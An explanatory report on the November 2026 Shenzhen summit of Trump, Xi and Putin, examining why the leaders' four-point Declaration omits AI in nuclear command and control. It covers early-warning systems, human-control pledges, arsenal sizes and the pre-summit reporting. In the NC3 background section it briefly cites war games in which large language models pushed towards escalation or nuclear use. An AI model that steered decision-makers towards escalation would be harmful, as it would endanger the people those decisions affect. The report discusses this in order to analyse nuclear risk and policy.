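# AI and nuclear weapons at the US–China–Russia leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026

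## Background: nuclear command, AI and human control

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026. They issued a short joint text, the "China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace" (the Declaration). Its four points do not mention artificial intelligence (AI).

The absence is notable because officials had been working on the subject. Negotiators from the three countries had looked for areas of possible agreement, and the role of AI in controlling nuclear weapons stood out among them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Исторический договор* (2026), which the Russian site InoSMI carried in translation a week before the summit. The trilateral meeting, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) called unprecedented, took place on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation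 (APEC) summit. How much the omission matters depends on where a machine could enter a decision to use nuclear weapons, and on what a sentence about it in a summit text would achieve.

### From the first warning to the launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and passes on the order. The American version is by far the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, added piece by piece over decades. They must all meet a requirement that *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always be usable when the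 president orders it, under any conditions, and must never go off by accident or without that order. Most of the argument about AI concerns the conflict between these two demands, because speed and automation help keep the weapons usable but can make accidental or unauthorized use more likely.

The process begins with satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine within minutes of lift-off. Radars on the ground then track the missile along its path. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes, so every later step has to fit into the time that remains. China is building a similar network. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) lists over-the-horizon radars, early-warning satellites and radars that detect low-flying cruise missiles, though mostly from secondary sources, because Beijing publishes little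 on the subject.

AI, broadly defined, is already used at this stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems in which rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory, and human operators check the result. Programmers write the rules for this kind of software. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. A machine-learning program instead infers patterns from examples, which lets it pick out complex signals but often makes it hard to reconstruct how it reached a result. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning centre, also uses a system called Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Previously, the data was held in separate systems, and no one at NORAD saw all of it together.

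Then somebody has to judge whether the signals amount to an attack. To guard against false alarms, American practice requires two independent sources that rest on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as an error. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that software that sorts the data faster could leave leaders more time, but could also report an attack when there is none or miss a real one. There have been so few nuclear crises that there is hardly any historical record on which to train it. If one program merges the satellite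 and radar data before an officer sees either, a fault in that program also affects both, and the second source can no longer be used to check the first.

Once officers report an attack, the leader confers with advisers and considers prepared options. Software could summarise intelligence, rank the options or predict how the adversary will respond. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that commanders will receive a machine-generated list of responses that neglects creative, human-centred solutions. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. Su and colleagues also cite several studies and war games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, pushed towards escalation or nuclear use. These results are a good reason to test current systems, but they are a poor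 measure of how those systems would behave, because they come from simulations and one of the experiments dates from 2024, several generations of models ago.

In the United States, the president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. In China, the decision rests with the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces. According to a study that Saalman cites, its orders are expected to go straight to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 includes the receipt of data on missile launches among the factors in the decision, so sensor data matters directly there too. In principle, a computer program could take over the decision and order a launch whenever certain conditions held.

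American command posts then send the order in coded messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Specially equipped aircraft and hardened satellites are in reserve in case an attack destroys the ground stations. AI is probably useful here for routine tasks such as predicting which equipment is about to fail. But Cortino and Murphy warn that an adversary could use AI to disrupt orders or sensor data, causing confusion in a crisis. The US Congress addressed a similar concern in the defence law for 2025, which declares that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities.

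The last step is the launch, which American crews carry out by hand. The same law lists "positive human actions" in executing the president's decision as a principle that AI should leave intact. Software could replace the crews. AI also has more ordinary uses in the weapon itself, such as guidance. Saalman's survey of AI-related functions includes the precision guidance of China's DF-26 missile.

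The phrase "AI in nuclear command" covers three different things. In machine launch, a program orders or carries out the use of nuclear weapons without a person deciding. In machine advice, a program shapes the options or recommends one, and a person chooses. In machine-assisted warning, a program helps people judge whether missiles are on their way. The public worries mostly about machine launch, for which there is the least evidence. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, write that AI is now assumed to serve mainly in support roles, such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. They present this as an assumption and stress how secret these systems are. The better-documented uses are in warning, where a mistake can mislead a leader even if that leader remains entirely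 free to decide.

### What human control means

Human control is the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in November 2024. The principle forbids letting a machine decide to launch, but as worded it allows machines to advise leaders and help warn of attacks, however much this shapes what a leader believes.

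Other commitments are broader. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. A human in the loop has to act before the system can proceed, whereas a human on the loop watches it run and can step in. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warning and advice a president receives.

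Su and colleagues found no shared definition of human control among governments. Some may take it to mean a human in the loop, others a human on the loop or another arrangement, and none has fully specified which actions must remain under human control. Kimball calls the principle necessary but, for the same reason, insufficient. Three governments could therefore sign the same sentence on human control and each mean something different by it, though all would have ruled out a system with no human control.

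### Treaties, declarations and readouts

How binding such a sentence would be depends on the type of document it appears in. A treaty creates obligations under international law. States usually sign it and then ratify it at home, and its terms tend to be exact. Arms-control treaties often add inspections or data exchanges so that each side can check the other. Even then, no court can force a nuclear power to comply.

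A joint declaration is weaker. The leaders agree on one wording, which each can later cite against the others, but normally nobody ratifies it and breaking it has political consequences but no legal ones. How firmly such a text commits them depends largely on its verbs. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the official English version, "reaffirmed" marks an existing position and "plan to" marks an intention. The statement that the countries "will conduct" a dialogue on nuclear risks is a promise, but it gives no date.

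A pair of separate readouts is weaker still. A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side need not have approved. If a phrase appears in only one government's readout, that government can say the two agreed on it, while the other can stay silent or deny it. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi took this form, with each side putting out its own statement, according to the South China Morning Post. It has remained at that level, and Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. A treaty was never close, so the realistic step up for the Shenzhen leaders was from two parallel summaries to one sentence that all three accepted.

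This ranking also helps describe what happened to each item on the summit's agenda. An item was "agreed" if it stands in a text that all three governments accepted. It was "discussed only" if a participant says that someone raised it but no text records it. It was "deferred" if the governments assigned it to a named later process; a future dialogue that might take up the subject does not count. It was "dropped" if officials prepared it beforehand but it does not appear in the text, the participants' accounts or any later process. The choice between "discussed only" and "dropped" can depend on a single remark at a press conference, so these two labels need the most care.

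### Three arsenals and no treaty

The three countries came to Shenzhen with very unequal forces. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a table that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, give these estimates for 2026:

| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Of these, deployed | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
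| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |

Governments keep their warhead numbers secret, and estimates vary slightly. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia's stockpile held about 4,600 warheads. In July, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China had about 600. The variation between estimates does not change the proportions: Russia has about seven times as many usable warheads as China, and the United States has about six times as many.

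Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but they expect its warhead stockpile to remain much smaller. The Pentagon has forecast that China will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

The three countries also keep their nuclear weapons at different levels of readiness, which affects the risk from AI. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the number of warheads on high alert worldwide at 2,100 to 2,200, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads away from their missiles. A false warning is most dangerous where weapons can be launched within minutes, so for now the risk from faulty machine-assisted warning is greatest in the United States and Russia. The risk may be growing in China,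 which is developing an early-warning system and may have begun to keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

Until 2026, the New START treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. The two countries signed it in 2010, and it capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*). According to the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), the treaty entered into force in February 2011, the parties used its single five-year extension in 2021, Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it ended on 5 February 2026.

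In September 2025, the Kremlin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never answered before the treaty expired. In an interview published in January 2026, he said, "If it expires, it expires. We'll do a better agreement." No treaty now limits the size of US or Russian strategic forces, and the official data that New START provided are no longer available.

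In Trump's view, the better agreement has to include China, which has long refused to join. China argues, according to a summary in the South China Morning Post, that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two and that Washington and Moscow must first make deep cuts. This argument has some force, because a common ceiling at China's present level would require the United States and Russia to scrap more than four-fifths of their stockpiles, while a ceiling near theirs would allow China to build several thousand more warheads. The United States argues that a treaty with Russia alone would leave out the fastest-growing arsenal.

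Both sides of that dispute appeal to strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for a decisive advantage. The three leaders committed themselves to it in Shenzhen. Two months earlier, Kimball complained in a piece for the Washington-based Arms Control Association that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

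## How AI came onto the agenda before the summit

Officials suggested a three-way meeting well before they had settled its agenda. On 1 September 2026, Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign-policy aide, said the three leaders could meet on the sidelines of the APEC summit, according to Financial News' *Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin May Hold Trilateral Talks at APEC* (2026).

In September, AI was a subject for talks between Washington and Beijing. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists it among the topics of Xi's visit to the White House that month. The South China Morning Post reported that Trump and Xi had discussed "superintelligence" in September. The Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all AI since that month, so the term does not indicate that they discussed especially advanced systems. Nuclear weapons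 were a separate subject, which Trump wanted to discuss with both Xi and Putin. The pledge that surfaced in November would have covered both AI and nuclear weapons.

### Trump's subject and China's objection

In October Trump said that the leaders would have to talk about nuclear weapons and disarmament, and that they would schedule a meeting on denuclearisation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that Trump planned to raise nuclear weapons with the other two leaders, according to *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США* (2026), a short item in the Russian business daily Kommersant.

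Denuclearisation literally means giving up nuclear weapons. Diplomats mostly use the word about North Korea, but Trump applies it to the great powers. US officials later described his subject as nuclear arms reductions, which is probably closer to what Washington was asking for, but China was unwilling to accept even those.

On 21 October Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, told the Russian state news service Vesti that the three sides had a "hypothetical readiness" to meet but no clearly defined agenda. He said the Americans wanted to talk about nuclear disarmament, the Chinese did not, and Russia was ready for either. He also warned against grand comparisons such as a "new Yalta", a reference to the 1945 conference at which the American, British and Soviet leaders discussed the shape of post-war Europe.

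Peskov's account of another government's position would normally call for caution, but Beijing states the same position itself. Three weeks earlier, Peskov had told the state news agency RIA Novosti that Moscow knew China's view of arms-control talks and had not heard of any change in it. Besides demanding deep American and Russian cuts, China says that it would never use nuclear weapons first and that it keeps only the minimum it needs to deter an attack. A government that describes its arsenal this way has little to offer in a negotiation over the number of weapons. Even putting disarmament on a leaders' agenda would also have been a step towards accepting Trump's demand for a three-way agreement.

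Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) made that forecast for an earlier round of talks in May. It also said the United States had accused China of secret nuclear tests. China denied the accusation, and the organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty could not substantiate it. Chatham House warned that the talks could break down early if Washington pressed too hard on the issue.

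Russia gave up little by saying it was ready "for either". As long as China refused, Moscow could appear flexible without having to say what cuts it would accept itself.

On 4 November Peskov said the sides were still working on the agenda, according to Sputnik's *Agenda of Possible Meeting Between Putin, Xi, Trump in China* (2026). On 8 November he told Vesti that the three sides were sketching out possible items, that one side favoured some items another thought quite pointless, and that they would have to find a consensus. He still spoke of the meeting as something that might not happen. This time he did not say which country objected to what, and he did not mention AI.

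The same day, eleven days before the meeting, Trump said publicly that one of his meetings in China would be with Putin and Xi and would cover many questions, including nuclear disarmament. China, the host, did not want to discuss disarmament.

### The SCMP report of 11 November

On 11 November the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited unnamed people with knowledge of the talks as saying that the meeting could produce a commitment to control AI in nuclear arsenals, as part of a wider programme on global governance. Representatives of the three countries had been discussing the agenda and protocol for several weeks. Working groups had considered AI in critical weapons systems and a possible joint statement on preventing nuclear war.

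By this account, AI rose to the top of the agenda partly because other subjects fell away. The sources said that the war in Ukraine and the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula were largely off the agenda, and that the negotiators were now looking for areas where they could agree. One source said China believed that the United States and Russia should deal with Ukraine directly, and that Korea was a matter for the United States and North Korea. In Seoul, where Korean denuclearisation was the main news, Kim (2026) wrote in *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중* that easier questions of global governance had in effect pushed the sensitive ones aside.

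The same source said AI suited the occasion because it was a safe and rather well-worn topic on which the three could easily reach a result, and because it fitted existing policy. A sentence about human control does not require anyone to give up warheads, so China's complaint about unequal arsenals does not apply to it. Nor does it require anyone to reveal how many missiles they have or let inspectors in. The United States and China had also used such a sentence in 2024, and officials who have only days to prepare a text usually reuse wording that their leaders have already approved.

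Outside experts were making a broader version of this argument. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which introduces a new research project at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreement may be easier on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. It notes that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document and that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. Concern about AI, however, has already led to some modest progress outside the traditional arms-control formats.

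The description "easy" applied mostly to Washington and Beijing, however. A text for all three leaders also needed Russia's agreement, but the same SCMP article noted that Russia was warier than China of formal limits on AI in nuclear command and had not openly backed the position the other two shared.

It is also unclear how much the pledge would have covered. The article refers variously to AI in nuclear arsenals, AI's role in commanding nuclear weapons, and AI in critical weapons systems. A rule about command could be as narrow as a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons, while a rule about critical weapons systems might cover missile guidance or even conventional weapons. The working groups may have considered several versions, or the sources may have used the terms loosely.

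One source said that Beijing saw progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to stabilise its overall relations with the United States. Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) highlighted this point for Chinese readers. If the source is right, Beijing may have cared less about the wording of a pledge than about reaching some agreement in this field without discussing the size of its own arsenal.

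### What else was on the table

According to the SCMP, the United States continued to press for a three-way discussion of nuclear limits with China and Russia. One source said that China had responded by offering to discuss nuclear transparency, as a simpler alternative to full talks on strategic stability.

Transparency here means telling other governments more about one's forces, such as their number, their purpose or the plans for expanding them. This would have been a considerable offer from China, given how little it publishes. It would also have constrained China less than a ceiling, since a country can describe its arsenal and go on building it. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, who did not specify what China would disclose. A discussion about transparency could include a first exchange of data, or it could consist only of arguments that secrecy protects the weaker side.

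Another candidate was launch notification, which means telling other states about a missile test in advance so that they do not mistake it for an attack. The subject had gained some urgency in July, when China tested a submarine-launched missile and drew sharp criticism because, according to the SCMP, it had not notified other countries as standard practice requires. Perry World House counts the launch as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024, and writes that it highlighted outsiders' uncertainty about why China is expanding its nuclear forces.

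A notification rule would have been more concrete than the AI pledge, because the other two governments would have known within minutes of a test launch whether the launching government had announced it. The rule would also have helped officers at the warning centres, who could have checked an unexpected signal against a list of announced tests before deciding whether it was an attack.

The SCMP also mentioned some less likely proposals, including an agreement to ban cyberattacks. Such a ban would be harder to keep than a notification rule, because the victim of a cyberattack often cannot prove who was behind it.

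The newspaper asked Heather Williams, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, for a forecast. Williams thought that the three countries could jointly reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. This would commit them to nothing new, because China, the United States and Russia had already accepted the formula as permanent members of the UN Security Council, but she said that it carried a lot of weight among nuclear specialists. She considered launch notification the easiest substantive agreement to reach. She also thought that some understanding on human control over nuclear weapons was possible, and noted that Trump was still keen to work with China and Russia on AI.

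Her ranking differs from that of the newspaper's source, who described AI as the easy win. The two may have been judging different things. An AI pledge is easy to write because it need not change what anybody does. A notification agreement requires a new habit, though it takes little effort and already counts as normal practice. In the end the leaders did issue the statement on nuclear war, the least demanding item on her list.

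In *Trilateral “Denuclearization”*, published two days before the SCMP article, Williams (2026) urged Washington to use the talks to lay the groundwork for three-way arms control, promote transparency and outcompete Beijing and Moscow in nuclear diplomacy. These aims were more ambitious than what she expected from the meeting. Trying to outcompete Beijing and Moscow also fits a little awkwardly with pursuing arms control, since any agreement would need them as partners.

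Other specialists wanted the leaders to start a process of expert talks, a goal the meeting could meet without addressing AI. On the eve of the meeting, Zhang (2026) argued in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that one day was too short to negotiate warhead numbers but long enough for the leaders to agree on principles and instruct experts to begin negotiating. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, similarly argued in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that a commitment by the leaders to start expert dialogues, with clear directives, would be a significant outcome in itself.

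### One article and its echoes

Sputnik, Kim's newspaper in Seoul, Kommersant, Vesti and Izvestia all reported the AI item within four hours of one another on 11 November, and all cited the SCMP for it. Someone searching the news that afternoon would have found half a dozen reports in several languages, which made the item look better confirmed than it was.

The claim also grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. The SCMP's sources had said the meeting might produce a commitment. Kommersant described an agreement on controlling AI in the nuclear sphere as the aim of the talks. InoSMI gave its translation a headline about a historic treaty, although the article discussed no such treaty.

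Officials, meanwhile, continued to name subjects other than AI. On 13 November, The Star's *Rubio raises US-China-Russia trilateral in phone call with Wang* (2026) reported that Rubio had raised the three-way meeting with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, as they made final preparations for Trump and Xi's bilateral meeting. The White House had confirmed the trilateral meeting by the next day. According to the summary in CNA's *Trump, Xi, Putin to hold historic meeting in China* (2026), US officials said Trump planned to discuss nuclear arms reductions and the war in Iran.

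China also confirmed the meeting. Zhang quotes Beijing as saying that the leaders would exchange views on "promoting strategic stability in major-power relations". The phrase mentions neither disarmament nor arms control, and is broad enough to cover AI in nuclear command, missile defence, the war in Ukraine or almost anything else that great powers disagree about. Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold the meeting but announced it in different terms, so the gap that Peskov had described in October remained.

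Two other items from that week are not confirmation, though they could be read that way. A preview by the French news agency AFP, *Global powers head to Asia with trade, AI, security in focus*, listed "AI safeguards" and nuclear disarmament as separate subjects facing Trump, Xi and Putin. "AI safeguards" could just as well refer to the general conversation about AI that Trump and Xi had begun in September. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the meetings of senior APEC officials, said on the record that the members had reached an important consensus on AI, as AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reported. He was talking about the safe and responsible use of AI across APEC's 21 economies, not about nuclear command.

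None of these officials publicly confirmed before the meeting that AI in nuclear command was on the agenda. The SCMP report could still be right, because governments rarely announce what their working groups are drafting, especially when they may not agree on a text. The report also fits Peskov's public statements that the three sides disagreed about disarmament and were looking for items they could all accept. Its sources mentioned a joint statement against nuclear war, which appeared eight days later. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula was an obvious choice and Williams had predicted it without claiming inside knowledge.

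There are also reasons to doubt the article's account. Much of its detail is about China's offer on transparency, its hopes for relations with Washington, and its views on who should negotiate about Ukraine and Korea. This suggests that at least one source knew Beijing's thinking well, but it is weaker evidence of what Washington or Moscow had accepted. A government that wants to keep disarmament off the agenda also benefits from a story that the real subject is AI, though nothing in the article shows that anyone planted it.

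The sources may also have overstated how firmly the agenda was set. They said Ukraine was largely off it, but on the day of the meeting The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) presented the talks as a chance to start resolving the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

Officials from the three countries probably discussed AI in nuclear command in the weeks before Shenzhen. It is much less certain that the subject was as central as the SCMP's sources suggested, and no public evidence shows that the negotiators had agreed on a sentence about it. No named participant supported this account until after the meeting, when Putin said that the leaders had talked about AI.

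## The meeting of 19 November and the text of the Declaration

### The APEC session and the separate meetings

The trilateral meeting took place late in the day. That morning, Xi opened the closed-door session of APEC's 21 leaders and urged them to keep trade and technology development open (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Putin, who had not attended an APEC summit for nine years, called for unity. Trump spoke mostly about the American economy but also promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements".

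Xi and other Asian leaders, by contrast, want governments to regulate AI and share it fairly, for the sake of financial stability, cybersecurity and equitable growth. But Trump's remark was about regulating the industry. A rule that people must decide on nuclear launches would not restrict any AI company, so the speech is weak evidence of how Trump would have treated one.

APEC's leaders negotiate their own declaration, which is easy to confuse with the one that Trump, Xi and Putin issued. The two also overlap on energy. That evening RT's *Опубликована совместная декларация лидеров России, США и КНР по итогам саммита* (2026) linked to news that the APEC leaders had agreed to work together on energy security, which the three-power text also covers. The consensus on AI that Chen Xu had announced two days earlier belongs to APEC, a forum for trade and growth that does not deal with nuclear forces.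 Wording on AI in an APEC document would therefore not be an agreement about nuclear command, even though China, Russia and the United States are all members.

Before the trilateral meeting, Trump saw Xi and Putin separately. The talks with Xi were the two leaders' third substantial meeting of 2026, according to The Straits Times. They discussed oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and Chinese purchases of American farm goods. They also agreed to cut tariffs on both sides by $30 billion, according to *Trump, Putin, Xi release 4-point Declaration toward Peace following trilateral meeting* (Stevenson, 2026). Trump had added the meeting with Putin to the schedule. Trump and Putin had last held talks in Alaska in 2025, when they failed to reach a deal on the war in Ukraine.

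### Ninety minutes at the Kylin Villa

The three leaders met in the Kylin Villa, a lakeside residence in wooded hills. Earlier visitors include the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il and envoys of the Dalai Lama, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). CNA published *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented trilateral talks* (2026) at 16:30 local time. Xi chaired what Xinhua called the first face-to-face meeting between the leaders of the three countries.

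According to Lenta.ru's *Путин, Трамп и Си Цзиньпин приняли декларацию о мире* (2026), Putin brought Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, Finance Minister Anton Siluanov, Ushakov and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration. Belousov's presence would fit a discussion of nuclear weapons, and Siluanov's a discussion of oil and sanctions, but nothing can be inferred from the list about whether AI was to be discussed.

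The meeting opened with about ten minutes of statements on camera, as the headline of Life.ru's *Три лидера и десять минут перед камерами* (2026) indicates. Trump said the three countries were uniquely placed to discuss how to "reduce the number of nuclear weapons on Earth" and lessen the risk that anyone would use them. "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up," he added. Xi said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and called for adherence to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and for global strategic stability. Putin recalled that the three countries had won the Second World War together, and spoke of shared interests in settling regional conflicts, including the one in Ukraine. None of these reported remarks mentioned AI.

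The themes of Xi's nuclear remarks (the sentence on nuclear war, the prevention of proliferation, and strategic stability) all appear in some form in the Declaration that followed. Of the two aims Trump had named, the Declaration includes only the second, reducing the risk of use. The "calls for fewer nuclear weapons" in a later Straits Times headline came from individual leaders and are not in the joint text.

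After the opening statements the journalists had to leave, and the leaders talked for roughly another eighty minutes. The talks ended at 18:07 Shenzhen time, according to a headline in *Россия, Китай и США договорились вести диалог о снижении ядерных рисков* (2026), from the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. Xinhua published the Declaration in Chinese at 18:47, and the Kremlin had released it in Russian by 18:52.

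Forty minutes is very little time to draft a joint text, clear it with three delegations and prepare it in several languages. Officials had almost certainly finished or nearly finished the Declaration before the leaders sat down, as they usually do at summits. If so, AI was probably already missing from the text when the closed talks began, and anything the leaders then said about it came too late to change the wording.

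At 18:47, the same minute that Xinhua published the Chinese text, Lenta.ru reported in a headline that the three leaders had cancelled a joint statement on the results of the talks. Since the written text was being published, the headline most likely referred to a joint appearance before the press rather than to a last-minute breakdown. Trump left Shenzhen without commenting on the meeting.

### Three governments, three versions

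At first it was unclear whether Washington endorsed the document. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026), an earlier version of the Reuters report, attributed news of the agreement to China and Russia alone. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a line-by-line commentary for Newsweek, used the text "as distributed by China and Russia". If Washington's position had remained unclear, the Declaration would have been closer to a readout than to a joint text.

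The White House removed the doubt the same evening by publishing its *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) online at 21:53 Shenzhen time, about three hours after the Chinese and Russian versions. The later Reuters report therefore described a joint declaration released by all three powers. Nothing suggests that the delay reflected a disagreement over the wording. The four points, which Stevenson reprinted from the White House website, match Xinhua's English text except for punctuation and the order of the countries in point 1. The Kremlin's English version also has the same wording on UN reform, judging by the passage quoted in The Insider's *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt “peace declaration”* (2026).

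The Chinese and Russian texts differ slightly from the English one. The table lists the main differences, with the Chinese and Russian phrases translated literally. The Russian title comes from RIA Novosti's *Россия, США и Китай приняли декларацию по итогам трехсторонних переговоров* (2026), and the other Russian wording comes from RT.

| | Chinese text | Russian text | White House text |
|---|---|---|---|
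| Online by (Shenzhen time) | 18:47 | 18:52 | 21:53 |
| Order of countries in the title | China, Russia, US | Russia, China, US | US, Russia, China |
| Kind of declaration | "peace declaration" | "declaration on peace" | "Declaration toward Peace" |
| Commitment on the UN | to promote its reform | to its reform | to reform it |
| What international courts must not abuse | their jurisdiction | their powers | their jurisdiction |
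| Nuclear war | "cannot be won and must not be fought" | "can have no winners and must never be unleashed" | "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| Nuclear talks | the three "will conduct dialogue" | the three "will conduct dialogue" | the three "will conduct a dialogue" |

The order of the countries follows protocol, since each government customarily names itself first in its own copy of a joint document. The White House also calls Xi "State Chairman", a literal translation of his Chinese title, which Xinhua's English text gives as "President".

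Some of the other differences could matter in an argument over what the leaders had agreed. The Russian wording on courts is a little broader because it refers to abuse of powers rather than jurisdiction. A court abuses its jurisdiction by taking a case it has no right to hear, but it could abuse its powers in a case it has every right to hear. On nuclear war, the Russian text uses "unleashed", which puts the blame on whoever starts one, while "fought" could also cover the side that fires back. "Unleashed" is customary in the Russian form of this sentence and is not a sign of a dispute in Shenzhen. Only the English text has "a dialogue", which sounds more like a single organised process than "dialogue" does, because Chinese and Russian have no articles.

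### UN reform, fuel and the International Criminal Court

The Declaration is about 220 words long in English. In a short preamble, the leaders thank China for hosting them and commit themselves to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". Beijing had announced the meeting as an exchange of views on promoting strategic stability, so the text uses its preferred term. Croucher objects to the word "maintaining", pointing out that New START had expired in February. The leaders did not define strategic stability, so each government can describe its own weapons programmes as a contribution to it.

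In point 1 the three countries, as permanent members of the UN Security Council, commit themselves to reforming the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges and serve its basic mission of peace and security. They name no particular reform and set no deadline. They could not amend the UN Charter alone, because an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the member states and all five permanent members, including Britain and France. In the Chinese text, the three will promote reform, which is closer to what they can do. As Croucher points out, they also do not identify what is wrong with the UN, which makes the commitment almost impossible to check. Proposals to enlarge the Security Council and to weaken the UN's investigators would both count as reform.

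In Point 2, the three countries "plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum ...", such as diesel and petrol, for the benefit of all nations, and reaffirm the importance of stable energy flows. This is in principle the easiest of the four points to check, because analysts can measure fuel output. But the leaders gave no amount, starting level or date, and in the United States private companies decide how much to refine.

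The state of the oil market would make it even harder to credit the Declaration with any increase. Croucher describes rival American and Iranian blockades around the Strait of Hormuz, diesel at $6 in the United States, and Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries. If fuel supplies recovered in 2027, the end of a blockade would be a more likely cause than a sentence in the Declaration.

In point 3 the leaders recognise that state consent and the immunities of state officials are "of paramount importance", and agree that the International Criminal Court (ICC) and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. State consent is the idea that an international court should have authority only over states that have accepted it. None of the three countries belongs to the ICC, which issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in March 2023 over the unlawful transfer of Ukrainian children. Before the meeting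 Trump said the court "has gotten out of ...".

In this point the three governments state an opinion and make a demand of a court that did not take part in the talks, but they do not commit themselves to anything new. The closest thing to a test is whether they respect the principle themselves, and Croucher gives an awkward example. In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York, where he is asking a judge to dismiss the charges because he was a head of state. The US government replies that it stopped recognising him as Venezuela's legitimate president in 2019. A government that decides for itself whom to recognise can therefore accept the principle of immunity and still put a foreign leader on trial.

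None of these points has a deadline or any means of verification, so the difficulty of verifying a promise about AI in nuclear command would not by itself have kept one out of the text.

### What point 4 covers

The Declaration covers nuclear weapons in two sentences, totalling 36 words. In the first, "the three heads of state" reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the second, "the three countries" undertake to conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The subject changes at the same point in the Chinese and Russian texts. The first sentence records the leaders' own view, while the second is a promise by their governments that would in principle still apply under the leaders' successors.

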